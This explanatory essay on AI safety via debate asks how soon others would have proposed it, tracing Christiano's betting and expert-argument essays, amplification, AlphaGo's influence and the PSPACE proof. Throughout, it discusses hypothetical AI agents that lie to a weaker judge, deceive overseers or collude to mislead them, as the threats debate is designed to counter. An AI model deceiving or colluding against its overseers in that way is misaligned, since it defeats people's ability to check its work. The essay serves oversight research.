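# How soon would AI safety via debate have been proposed without its authors?

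## The debate proposal and the question of its timing

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence systems whose work people cannot fully check on their own. Two AI agents argue over the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and the agents learn from the verdicts. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* in May 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. How much later someone else would have proposed it depends on what counts as the same proposal and on which of the three we suppose were not involved.

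### The oversight problem

Irving and colleagues began by observing that some tasks are harder to supervise than others. If a person can do the task, such as labelling a picture, a system can learn by imitation. If a person cannot do the task but can recognise a good result, as in their example of a robot doing a backflip, the system can learn from the person's judgements. For still harder tasks, even the person's judgement fails, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice.

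A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person would then have to decide whether the flaw is real, which may be just as hard as finding it. The criticism may itself contain a mistake, which someone would have to point out, and that objection could be mistaken too. Irving and colleagues proposed having two agents compete by exchanging such objections until they reach a point simple enough for a person to settle.

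### How the game works

The basic version has five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

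The judge also needs an instruction, such as to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". The system trains by self-play, which means it improves by competing against copies of itself. One network can play both sides to keep them about equal in strength, because a much stronger agent could tell lies that its opponent couldn't expose. Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so "AI safety via debate" suggests training another model to predict them and letting it judge most of the games. After training, a user can take an agent's opening answer and skip the argument.

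"AI safety via debate" illustrates the proposal with a question about where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who heard no more might well prefer it. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent no longer believes it can change the judge's mind and gives up.

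Neither Alice nor Bob lists everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches or the weather in February. All the possible points and counterpoints form a huge tree, and a single debate follows one path through it. The path is informative only if strong opponents chose it. If Bob had a better objection to Alaska, he would have used it, so his failure to win is evidence that the objections he left out would have failed too. It also follows that an agent may not change its answer during the debate. If Alice responded to the Bali suggestion by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

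Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, so training agents to win also makes them honest. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. They supported it with an analogy to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question.

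Soon after publication, a commenter in the online discussion *AI Safety via Debate* objected to the vacation example, asking why Alice would bring up the passport at all if she knew there was a strong reply. Irving conceded that the example was too simple and that he was not satisfied with the existing picture of what a near-optimal debate would look like. So in 2018 it was still largely guesswork how skilled players would behave, even though the rules of the game were clear.

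### The digit experiment

The authors ran one machine experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Language models were too weak in 2018 for real arguments, so two players revealed pixels instead of making statements. Both players saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn and four or six in total. Players could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them.

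Before the debates, the researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and froze it. They used its accuracy on random pixels as the baseline for the debates.

| Pixels revealed | Judge on random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns give the share of images on which the honest player won. The last column is closest to the proposal, because each player names its digit before the first pixel is revealed. For every image, the researchers played out all nine possible lies and credited the liar if any of them worked, so the honest player could not benefit from a badly chosen lie. Commitment still made a large difference, because a liar who had not committed could wait to see which wrong digit best fit the revealed pixels.

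These are good results for the game, but the setting favored honest players. They could reveal only true pixels, whereas people debating in sentences can say false things. The players knew more than the judge about one picture, which is a stand-in for reasoning better than the judge about a hard question. The judge was also a classifier, without the human habits that *AI safety via debate* lists as worries, starting with belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems right. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the written stroke. An honest player could not prove that a digit was not an 8 by pointing at the blank space where an 8 would have had ink.

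The players also chose their moves by tree search, without any training. The search used 10,000 simulated continuations per move and had full access to the judge. This approximates perfect play, but it doesn't show whether agents that learn by self-play would ever play that well.

The authors tested debate with people only in informal games. Two human debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, argued about it in ordinary language, and could each show the judge a single pixel. The honest side tended to win. OpenAI's blog post, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), adds that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard. The authors left formal trials and most of the engineering for later. In 2022, Irving said on the AXRP podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that he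 still had not built the full system. Researchers have since used self-play to train debaters in language, for example in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

The May 2018 publication therefore presented an idea and a small demonstration. The counterfactual delay is the time from then until someone else would have made a comparable proposal. That person would have needed an idea and an argument for it, but not a working system, because the original did not include one.

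### What counts as the same proposal

A later scheme could resemble debate closely or only in spirit, so some test is needed. The one used here has four parts. A scheme counts as the same proposal if it has

- AI agents on opposing sides,
- a judge weaker than the agents, whether a person or a simpler program,
- a verdict that trains or supervises the agents, and
- an argument for why honesty should win.

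The 2018 paper "AI safety via debate" passes the test. It describes two agents in a zero-sum game, with a human judge who may understand far less than they do. The agents train by self-play with the judge's verdict as the reward, although the digit experiment left out this training. The paper's argument for honesty consists of its central claim, its reasoning about paths through a tree, and the PSPACE analogy. This argument doesn't have to be right for the paper to pass, because nobody knew in 2018 whether debate would work with human judges, and a rival proposal should not have to meet a higher standard than the original did.

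The test excludes some systems that nearly meet it. A courtroom has opposing sides and a jury that knows less than the expert witnesses, but the advocates are people and the verdict does not train them. A program that learns Go by playing itself has opponents, a trivially simple judge in the scoring rules, and a verdict that drives its training, but it makes no claims about the world that could be honest or dishonest.

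The requirement that the proposal include an argument for honesty is probably the part that matters most for timing. Rewarding a powerful AI system for being convincing sounds like training it to deceive, and *AI safety via debate* devotes a subsection to this worry. Someone else could have thought of having two AI systems argue before a person, then quickly dropped the idea, which becomes worth publishing once there is a reason to expect the dishonest system to lose.

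Irving himself gave a much wider definition on AXRP, where he said that debate in the broadest sense just means getting models to criticise themselves. He was fairly confident that such models would come, but less confident about the details. By then he had already dropped one detail of the 2018 proposal, the silent judge, because people need to ask clarifying questions and say what they have understood so far. The four-part test therefore sets no conditions on who may speak or when.

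The two definitions give very different answers. The wide one covers any arrangement in which an AI system criticises its own output or another system's. In 2018, OpenAI presented using AI to point out flaws as the step before the actual proposal, which was to turn the flaw-finding into a game. Many people could have taken that earlier step for ordinary engineering reasons, and arguably some had done so years before. In a generative adversarial network, a design from 2014, one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, which is a kind of criticism. Under a definition this loose, the delay is close to zero or has no meaning.

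The four-part definition requires somebody to combine all four parts and see why the combination might favour the truth. That is rarer, so the delay is longer. A stricter definition could require the same five rules and the same theorem, but then the delay would be close to infinite for almost any idea, since nobody repeats a paper exactly. The four-part definition is a compromise, and reasonable people could choose a different one. A scheme with three of the parts is still some evidence of how near others were, as long as we say which part is missing.

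### Without whom?

"Without its authors" can mean at least three things. Here it means without the authors' earlier work on AI safety as well as their work on the 2018 paper.

Had Irving alone been absent, most of the ideas behind debate would still have been available. Christiano and Amodei would still have been at OpenAI, working on amplification, Christiano's scheme in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts that AI assistants answer. Irving said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that he reached debate by thinking about amplification and talking a great deal with Christiano, and that the Go program AlphaGo also influenced him. Christiano had been thinking about related ideas for some time. In his essay *Of arguments and wagers*, on the site Arbital, Alice and Bob try to persuade a less informed Judy. In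 the 2018 thread *AI Safety via Debate*, one of the co-authors, evidently Christiano, mentions his "main argument in favor of debates in 2015". Irving's absence would probably have delayed the proposal only modestly, though somebody would still have had to turn these ideas into a definite game and write it up.

Without Irving and Christiano, amplification would have lacked its inventor, and the conversations that led to debate would not have taken place. Amodei would still have had OpenAI's resources and his interest in learning from human judgement, but it is hard to say whether he would have arrived at debate from there. He wrote the most relevant of his pre-2018 publications with Christiano.

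Without all three, debate would also lose part of its foundation. Christiano was the first author and Amodei the last of the 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences, the technique now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano later wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that debate builds directly on it. The 2017 paper had four other authors, including Jan Leike and Shane Legg, so the technique would quite possibly have appeared anyway, perhaps somewhat later. Debate could also have been proposed before RLHF worked well. The delays to RLHF and to the debate proposal would overlap, so adding them in full would overstate the total.

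Taken literally, the question means removing all three authors, which is the hardest case to reason about because so much else would change. OpenAI would also have hired other people to work on the same problem, and nobody can say who.

### Why the silence after 2018 is weak evidence

After the debate proposal was published in May 2018, researchers who needed the idea could find it, cite it and build on it, so they had no reason to invent it themselves. A short list of independent inventions since then would therefore not show that the idea was far ahead of its time.

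The proposal quickly reached the sort of people who might have come up with something similar on their own. OpenAI announced it on 3 May 2018. Six days later Beth Barnes presented it at Cambridge in a seminar titled *AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes 2018), and Irving afterwards hired her to run debate experiments with people. The theoretical paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) takes its game from Irving and colleagues, with full credit. Sam Bowman, in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described his own research agenda on debate between AI systems as a fork of a series of ideas that includes theirs. After May 2018, an outsider would not have recognised a similar proposal from any of these people as independent.

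The lack of an independent proposal since publication is only weak evidence about whether the idea was ripe, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of someone else proposing debate within three years is 90% in a "ripe" world and 10% in an "unripe" one, and the published paper reaches 95% of the people who might have done so. The chance of seeing no independent proposal is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 95.5% in the ripe world and 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 99.5% in the unripe one. Someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should lower their probability of the ripe one from 50% to about 49%. If nobody had published, three years without a proposal would have lowered it to 10%.

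Sociologists of science study this problem through "multiples", discoveries that several people make independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, took their frequency as evidence that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are attending to the problem. He also held that discoveries made only once are, in principle, multiples too. John Hedley Brooke, in an account of Merton's view, calls them "merely forestalled multiples", because the first publication stopped the others. Merton also used the example of Henry Cavendish, recounted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. It is a kind of natural experiment, because many of Cavendish's results remained unknown after his death and other scientists made the same discoveries again.

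Merton's argument can also be pushed too far. If every lone discovery counts as a forestalled multiple, the absence of independent proposals can never count against the theory, and the theory cannot establish that debate in particular was about to be found. His second condition, that an appreciable number of investigators be working on the problem, may also not have been met. The post that opened the 2018 discussion introduced the paper's three authors simply as "the OpenAI safety team", which suggests that the field was small.

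A scheme from someone who had not heard of the 2018 paper would be strong evidence that the idea was close, though little can be inferred from the absence of such schemes. Work from before 2018 is more useful, since publication cannot have suppressed it. Some people knew of the idea before the paper came out in May. Leike, Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna commented on early versions of debate, and the authors had discussed their work in January 2018 at a retreat run by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. A similar proposal from anyone in those conversations would count as independent only if records of it predated that winter.

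## How the authors reached debate: bets, amplification and AlphaGo

Christiano was writing about experts who argue before a less informed judge in 2014, about four years before the debate paper. He and Irving reached the 2018 proposal by a different route, through Christiano's later work on amplification and Irving's interest in AlphaGo. Christiano had much of the idea early but did not turn it into debate for years, so either the remaining step was hard or he had little reason to take it.

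### Betting on what the judge will believe

*Of arguments and wagers* appeared on the forum LessWrong in January 2020, but Christiano noted in a comment that the post was from 2014. At that time, OpenAI did not exist and Christiano was a graduate student. Filan (2021), introducing him on the AXRP podcast, says he received his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then did alignment research at OpenAI.

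In the essay, Alice and Bob disagree about whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty, and both want to convince Judy. She has less time than they do, lacks much of the background, and may not even understand the considerations that the answer depends on.

Christiano begins with an easier case, in which Judy could follow the argument if she spent long enough on it. To save time, she offers Alice and Bob a bet in which whoever she ends up agreeing with gains $100 and the other loses $100. If either refuses, she treats the matter as settled without hearing the arguments, but if both accept, she hears them out and picks a winner. They bet on Judy's eventual opinion because none of them can look up the truth about the minimum wage.

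Judy learns more by varying the odds. Suppose Alice and Bob, betting on opposite sides, are each willing to risk $200 to win $100. A bettor needs a two-thirds chance of winning to break even at those odds, and they can't both have one. Judy can take both bets, collect $200 from the loser, pay $100 to the winner and keep $100. She keeps raising the stakes until either their odds imply the same probability or her guaranteed profit is large enough to pay for the time it would take to listen to their argument. If they reach the same probability, she can adopt it as her own and skip the argument.

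This saves time, but Judy still has to be capable of judging the whole case. Christiano relaxes that requirement by letting the arguers bet on parts of the case. Suppose Alice offers a short summary of what a particular study found. If Bob thinks her summary is misleading, he offers his own, and they bet on which summary Judy would find more helpful in the original argument. That dispute can lead to further claims and bets. Judy learns what she would have believed about each intermediate claim if she had checked it, without having to hold the entire argument in her head.

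One rule is meant to stop tricks with words. Judy may use facts she has learned during the argument, but she must read each claim as she would have at the start. If Bob calls an algorithm "efficient", he can't win by explaining afterwards that the word has a technical meaning.

Christiano then replaces the money with attention points, each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time. An arguer who runs out of points can make no more claims. If there are N comparable claims, he advises keeping each stake below about 1/√N of the total pool. The luck in N independent bets grows in proportion to √N, so with larger stakes chance could easily decide who runs out. With 100 claims and a pool of ten hours, each bet can be worth up to an hour of Judy's attention. Checking all the claims would then take 100 hours, but she has agreed to spend only ten. If each claim rests on its own recursive argument, the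 time saved can grow exponentially.

### Counting the trees in North America

Christiano's worked example is a dispute over how many trees there are in North America. Alice and Bob are experts, and Judy knows nothing about the subject. In the simplest case, both experts know all the relevant facts and one of them, say Bob, wants to mislead Judy.

The two split the total into Canada, the United States and Mexico. If Bob's total is false, at least one of his three numbers must be false, because three true numbers would add up to the true total. Alice disputes that number. If Bob is willing to bet on it, they split that country too, for instance the United States into the land east and west of the Mississippi, and one of the new numbers must be false. Eventually they disagree about the number of trees on a particular hill, which is easy to settle.

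The three countries cover about 22 million square kilometres, and it takes only 31 halvings to reduce that to roughly one hectare. Bob can see where the argument will end, so he shouldn't be willing to bet much on the original lie, and Judy will probably never have to hear about the hill. Irving and colleagues use the same method in *AI safety via debate* to count prime numbers, with the opponents disputing smaller and smaller ranges.

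Christiano admits that real experts would have different information and combine several methods of estimating. If they can agree on a number, Judy can use it. Otherwise, Alice can expect to win only with high probability, no longer with certainty.

He closes by saying that the scheme is motivated by an "exotic application", delegating decisions to very intelligent machines. It aims to handle very complex disagreements between very intelligent arguers while using little of the overseer's time, which matters much more than the arguers' time. Debate has almost the same purpose.

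The case for honesty is weaker than in debate, though. A commenter on the 2020 repost worried that Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy on anything more complicated than a yes-or-no question. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, and that in general he was relying on some experts wanting to do so because it is the truth.

The betting rules also give Alice and Bob a reason to cooperate. Whenever Judy steps in, she profits at their expense, so both gain by settling the matter between themselves first. Christiano saw this as a benefit because it encourages them to do more research or consult someone else. But two machines that only maximize their points might settle by agreeing to lie. Debate removes this incentive by making the game zero-sum, so the agents have no shared profit to divide, however they coordinate.

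### Rewarding the more persuasive expert

Christiano came closer to the debate set-up in *Human arguments and AI control*, an essay on the site Arbital. He considered defining a good action as one he would judge to be good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. AI systems trained to be compelling would write the explanations. The definition is useful only if a person can tell good actions from bad ones using explanations written with no particular concern for honesty.

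AI systems at the time could not explain anything complicated, so Christiano proposed studying the problem with people. He imagined experts who don't care about the user or the truth, such as finance professionals advising a consumer on which product to choose. The user has little time and controls only the experts' incentives, much as AI designers control a system's training. The user could ask one expert for a recommendation, ask a second to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive. Christiano introduced this arrangement as "a simple and classical example" and apparently did not think he had invented anything.

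Three of the four parts are present, with human experts standing in for the AI agents. The argument for honesty is missing. He wants to find out whether any system of incentives would let the user extract the right answer, and he says he doesn't know of a literature on it. He suggests trying it for two to eight hours with a few experts, a judge who doesn't understand their field, and a question whose answer the researchers can check. He also warns that human experts may not try hard to deceive the judge, or may be bad at it, so a success with people might not carry over to machines. Irving and colleagues asked for much the same experiments in 2018.

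In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, another essay on Arbital, Christiano imagines having ten programs, each about as capable as a person. One or two are probably helpful and the rest may be malicious. Any program can propose an action, and any other can challenge it. The two then argue before Christiano, who uses the betting scheme to save time. If the challenge succeeds, he blocks the action and the challenger takes points from the proposer. Programs can spend their points on computing power.

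Christiano guessed that this would work if and only if the arguments worked. He was also relying on some of the programs being helpful. He warned that collusion becomes a significant concern when agents care only about collecting points.

The surviving copies of these two essays are undated, but both refer to an argument mechanism that Christiano had already written up, evidently the bets, and neither mentions debate as a finished proposal. They were almost certainly written between 2014 and 2018. They were also public. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, Christiano says the collection came from a blog on Medium and credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

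| Christiano's scheme | AI agents on opposing sides | Weaker judge | Verdict trains or supervises them | Argument for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets before Judy | People, with AI as the intended use | Yes | It settles the bets, with no training | Yes, if somebody will argue for the truth |
| Reward for the more persuasive expert | People standing in for AI | Yes | Yes, through the reward | No, he leaves it open |
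| Ten programs | Yes | Weaker in time, perhaps not in ability | Yes, it blocks actions and moves points | Only if some programs are helpful |

None of the three passes the four-part test, but together they contain nearly everything in it. They don't fully explain why two agents who care only about winning would end up telling the truth, though Christiano partly explained this with the trees.

### Amplification

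Christiano's main effort in the following years went into amplification, which has no opponents. It goes like this:

1. The person takes a hard question and writes several subquestions that should be easier.
2. The AI system answers the subquestions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The system trains on the original question and the combined answer, until it can produce such answers without the person.
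5. The improved system becomes the assistant for the next round, in which the person can take on harder questions.

LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* page describes a process that starts with weak but aligned systems and uses each one to build a slightly smarter system that is still aligned. If every question splits into three and the process runs for ten rounds, the final system approximates the result of working through a tree with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions at the bottom. The person works on only a small sample of the tree's branching points, and the system has to generalise to the rest.

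The scheme depends heavily on the person asking good subquestions. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute the example of studies in which researchers sent employers pairs of résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name, and the applicants with white-sounding names got more replies. Suppose someone with this bias uses amplification to assess a candidate. They could split the question into education, experience and so on, and the bias could affect every answer because they never think to ask whether the name is influencing their judgement. No assistant in the basic scheme is assigned to raise that question.

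Irving also found that amplification encourages people to think about how to think. He said that when the question was where to go on vacation, Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, another researcher in these discussions, leaned towards first asking how to decide where to go. That can lead to asking how to decide how to decide. In a debate, the agents can start by proposing destinations, such as Alaska and Bali.

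Christiano was describing amplification on his blog by 2016, when he published a long post setting out an explicit design called ALBA. He later recalled discussing a hard case, translating between two languages with the help of people who know only one of them, at a workshop he thought was in 2016. Until the middle of 2017, he said, he thought it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes. So for most of the time between the betting essay and debate, he had a favourite approach and no pressing need for another.

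The formal paper, which Christiano wrote with Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, took longer. It was still "in review" when the debate paper cited it in May 2018, and it came out that October. Someone reading the papers in order of publication would therefore have read about debate five months before the scheme behind it.

### How nearly the two schemes are the same

Irving and colleagues write in the amplification section of *AI safety via debate* that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". They then show that little has to change to get from one to the other.

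Human time is expensive, so a practical version of amplification also trains models to imitate the person. This version has three modules, just as debate has three participants. The Answerer answers questions, the Questioner produces subquestions, and the Checker puts the answers together.

| Job | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | Answerer | One debater |
| Chooses what to examine next | Questioner, which imitates a person's subquestions | The other debater, which wins by exposing errors |
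| Makes the final decision | Checker, which imitates a person | Judge, or a model that predicts the judge |

The main difference is in the middle row. The Questioner copies people, so it asks roughly the questions they would ask. If we instead reward it for helping the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's work, it becomes the Answerer's opponent, and the scheme is close to debate. Debate can also be made more like this scheme by training the debaters on statements written by people.

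The tree-counting example helps explain why this small change can save so much work. In amplification, a person would split the continent into countries and the countries into regions, ending up with an enormous number of small regions. If the total is wrong, the number for at least one of those regions must be wrong too. An opponent who knows the facts can trace the error down to that region, so a debate examines only the path that leads there.

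The authors claimed that debate has another advantage when there are too many possible subquestions. Suppose the traveller has 1,000 possible destinations and can compare only two at a time. Amplification would run something like a knockout tournament, which needs about ten levels because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A debate needs only two moves, because one agent names a destination and the other names a better one if it exists.

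This relies on the second agent being very good. In the 2019 interview, Irving gave the counterexample of a debate over whether black swans exist when there is only one in the world. The agent who denies that they exist can challenge its opponent to produce one. A perfect opponent would, but a real one may not find it, and then the false answer wins. Amplification requires less of any single step, which Irving considered perhaps its biggest advantage.

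The authors acknowledge that debate's advantage also disappears if designers give amplification an adversarial Questioner. The basic versions still differ in other ways, since debaters get one verdict on a whole game, while amplification gives feedback at each step. Debate also needs reinforcement learning, whereas the easiest forms of amplification can train on examples. The authors thought designers could adjust all of these in either direction. They also note that the two schemes correspond to two standard definitions of PSPACE in complexity theory, debate to the one using games and amplification to the one using recursion.

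In Filan (2021), an AXRP interview from April of that year, Beth Barnes began her explanation of debate by calling it "pretty closely related" to amplification. By then this was the normal way to introduce debate. It is less clear how obvious the relation was before anyone had both schemes to compare, since the table above is easy to fill in when both are already known.

### What AlphaGo added

Irving described the discovery of debate to the Future of Life Institute in March 2019. He had been thinking about amplification and was worried about its efficiency. If breaking questions into pieces made a system much slower or weaker, developers would prefer unsafe methods.

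He had also been considering a simpler approach, in which an AI system answers questions and people judge the answers. When the answers become too hard to follow, the designers add a module that explains them. The explanations may be hard to follow too, so they add a module to explain the explanations, and so on. For a long time this seemed to Irving like "ridiculous epicycles", with each layer adding complexity.

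AlphaGo changed his mind about both problems. The program became strong by searching through possible moves and countermoves and learning from the results. So this kind of deliberation could be what made training work, rather than a burden on it.

AlphaGo also suggested what the chain of modules should do. If the first explanation module looks for flaws in the answer, and the next looks for flaws in that criticism, the two have opposing objectives. However long the chain is, the odd-numbered modules, starting with the one that gives the answer, defend the answer, and the even-numbered modules attack it. Two players can therefore replace the whole chain, which makes it a zero-sum game, and machine learning was getting very good at such games.

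Irving also had theoretical reasons for liking this form. When two players have exactly opposed interests, efficient methods can find the best strategies for small games written out in full. Researchers believe that games with more players, or with partly shared interests, are much harder to solve in general. The algorithms available for such games were also more complicated and, in his view, didn't work as well.

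The authors later used Go to explain the whole proposal. A beginner can't tell whether a superhuman program's move is good. But the beginner can ask another copy of the program for its best reply, then for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the score is easy to count. *AI safety via debate* treats AlphaZero, the later program that also plays chess and shogi, as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

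The central step probably came between October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, and January 2018, when the authors were discussing their work at the Future of Humanity Institute's retreat. Irving speaks only of AlphaGo "coming out", but he describes a program that searches during training to improve its own training signal. That fits AlphaGo Zero much better than the first version, which DeepMind published in early 2016. The first version learned from human games and self-play, and used tree search mainly when it played matches. If Irving did mean the 2016 program, the idea took much longer to develop.

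On the likelier dating, the authors had a preliminary version within about three months of AlphaGo Zero and a published paper with an experiment within about seven. AlphaGo Zero prompted Irving's idea, so this speed counts against the view that debate was an old idea that only needed writing up.

### Amodei and the early readers

Amodei's part is much harder to establish. He is the third author of the debate paper and a co-author of the amplification paper, so he was working on the problem that led to debate. Irving's account of the discovery mentions Christiano but not Amodei. The paper names Irving as the corresponding author but doesn't list who contributed what. Amodei may have helped to shape the idea, supported the project as a senior colleague, or both. There is too little evidence to treat him as a separate source of the idea.

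The acknowledgements in *AI safety via debate* name 15 people. Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna commented on initial versions of debate. John Schulman and Harri Edwards commented on the paper in detail and suggested changes to its structure. Joshua Achiam, Chris Olah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped design the experiments. Catherine Olsson and Julia Galef discussed belief bias with the authors, and three others played the human version of the game. David Manley is the only person the authors single out from the January retreat. Robert Lord built the website.

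The authors don't credit anyone on the list with having had the same idea. This is mild evidence that nobody on the list had, because an early reader who had already thought of a similar scheme would have had good reason to mention it, and the authors would normally have said so.

The reference list also omits Christiano's own essays, including *Of arguments and wagers*, though it includes the amplification paper and the 2017 work on human preferences. Perhaps the authors thought a blog post wasn't worth citing, or Christiano no longer saw their work as descending from it. It is unknown whether Irving had read the essay, but he talked with Christiano so much that it could have influenced him even if he hadn't.

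### How short was the step?

Given the equivalence, debate may seem a short step for anyone working on amplification, since making the Questioner adversarial nearly turns amplification into debate. *AI safety via debate* ends by saying that if there are two such proposals "there are likely more", and encourages readers to look for them.

But very few people were in a position to take the step. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei wrote the amplification paper. Stuhlmüller was discussing the approach with Christiano and Irving by early 2019, and probably well before. The most active outside critics were Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a great deal about AI safety, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field. The EA Forum's page on Christiano cites Issa Rice's 2018 lists of Christiano's discussions with each of them. Other people read the blog and commented on it, but they wrote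 little about amplification in detail before debate. Of the detailed pieces on the LessWrong page, Yudkowsky's critique was posted there on 19 May 2018, a little over two weeks after OpenAI announced debate. A guide to Christiano's agenda by the user zhukeepa followed in July and an introduction by Ajeya Cotra in November.

So amplification had been public for around two years, and perhaps half a dozen people had engaged with it closely enough to matter. None of the others is known to have proposed debate in that time, which is weak evidence against the short-step view, though it would be strong evidence if the group had been larger. Dai and Yudkowsky were also mainly interested in whether amplification could work at all, so they had little reason to design a variant of it. Stuhlmüller did have a reason to work on variants, but if Irving described his preferences correctly, he favoured more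 careful decomposition by people over the use of opponents.

The rival view is that Irving's connection to self-play was the rare part. Christiano's record supports this. In 2014 he already had the ideas of a weaker judge and a recursive dispute, as well as the intended use, and at some point he added a reward for the more persuasive expert. He then worked on amplification for years, and debate appeared only after Irving started from the same material with AlphaGo in mind. Irving had also worked on neural networks for theorem proving at Google Brain, which may have made it natural for him to combine search with step-by-step argument.

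Still, self-play was common by the end of 2017. "AI safety via debate" cites successes in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2, and the last of these was OpenAI's own, which everyone there had heard of. It also notes that amplification, like debate, could benefit from training in the style of AlphaZero, so alignment researchers could borrow from these programs without thinking of debate. Irving had the more specific insight that looking for flaws is a contest, and that a contest rewards a learning system for producing the criticism the overseer needs.

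Christiano could probably have had that insight himself. He had already described a scheme that paid one expert to attack another's recommendation, and he was losing confidence in plain amplification just as AlphaGo Zero came out. It is hard to believe he would have missed the connection for many years, so removing Irving alone seems to delay debate only a little. But he did miss it, or didn't pursue it, for about three years after he first wrote about arguments between experts, so it is too strong to call the connection obvious, even to him.

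Someone outside this circle would have had much further to go to reach debate. Amplification, the bets, the paid experts and the arguing programs all came from Christiano. Without him, none of these routes to debate would have existed, and anyone else would have needed another reason to think that a weak judge can settle an argument between strong opponents.

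## Games and interactive proofs in complexity theory

Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, provides one such reason, independently of Christiano. Since 1976, researchers in the field have known that a limited judge can decide very hard questions by refereeing a game between two stronger players. *AI safety via debate* bases its PSPACE analogy on this result, so the mathematics was available for 42 years before the proposal. How much we can infer about timing from this depends on whether the mathematics led the authors to debate or only supported an idea they already had.

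### From one move to many

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question. For a question of 100 symbols, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, gave the debaters unlimited computing power, and worked out which questions the judge could settle.

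The questions the judge can answer alone make up the class P. A single agent can help by showing the judge a solution to check. Suppose a delivery company wants to know if there is a route through 50 towns shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Finding the route may be very hard, but once an agent shows it, the judge only has to add up the distances. Questions like this, where "yes" means there is a move the judge will accept, make up the class NP.

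Now suppose a school wants a timetable that leaves every class with a teacher whichever ten of its 50 teachers fall ill. An agent can show a timetable, but there are about ten billion combinations of ten absent teachers, too many for the judge to check. A second agent can name a combination that breaks the timetable, if there is one. The question has the form "there is a move such that for every reply, the judge accepts". Adding further moves and replies gives the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, such games can decide every problem in PSPACE.

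| Rounds | Form of the question | Class | Machine-learning counterpart in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge answers alone | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | There is a move | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | There is a move such that for every reply | Σ₂P, the second level of the hierarchy | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n | The same pattern, n moves long | ΣₙP, the nth level | n-round games |
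| Polynomially many | The same pattern, growing with the question | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The right-hand column shows why the authors care about the classes. The first row corresponds to tasks that people can do themselves, and the second to tasks that they can only judge. From the third row on, the judge needs a second agent.

The theorem in *AI safety via debate* is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play gives the right answer. The paper's proof takes only two sentences because it borrows the main step from a textbook. A standard way to prove it in full goes like this:

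1. Suppose a machine with S bits of memory can answer the question, counting as memory everything that affects its next step. It has at most 2^S possible states, so it must stop within 2^S steps. If it ran longer, it would return to an earlier state and loop forever.
2. Alice claims that the machine ends with the answer "yes". She writes down its state halfway through the run.
3. Bob says which half of the run he disputes. Alice writes down the state halfway through that half, and Bob chooses again.
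4. After S halvings, only one step of the machine is left in dispute, and the judge checks it.

If Alice is right, she can report the machine's true state every time, and Bob will never find a false step. If she is wrong, at least one half of the computation contains an error, as in Christiano's dispute about trees. Bob chooses that half each time and ends at a step that fails the check. A machine with 100 bits of memory may run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but the argument about it takes only 100 halvings.

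Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE either. A machine can go through every possible debate in turn and work out who wins with perfect play. This takes exponential time, but because the machine can reuse its memory, it needs room for only one debate at a time.

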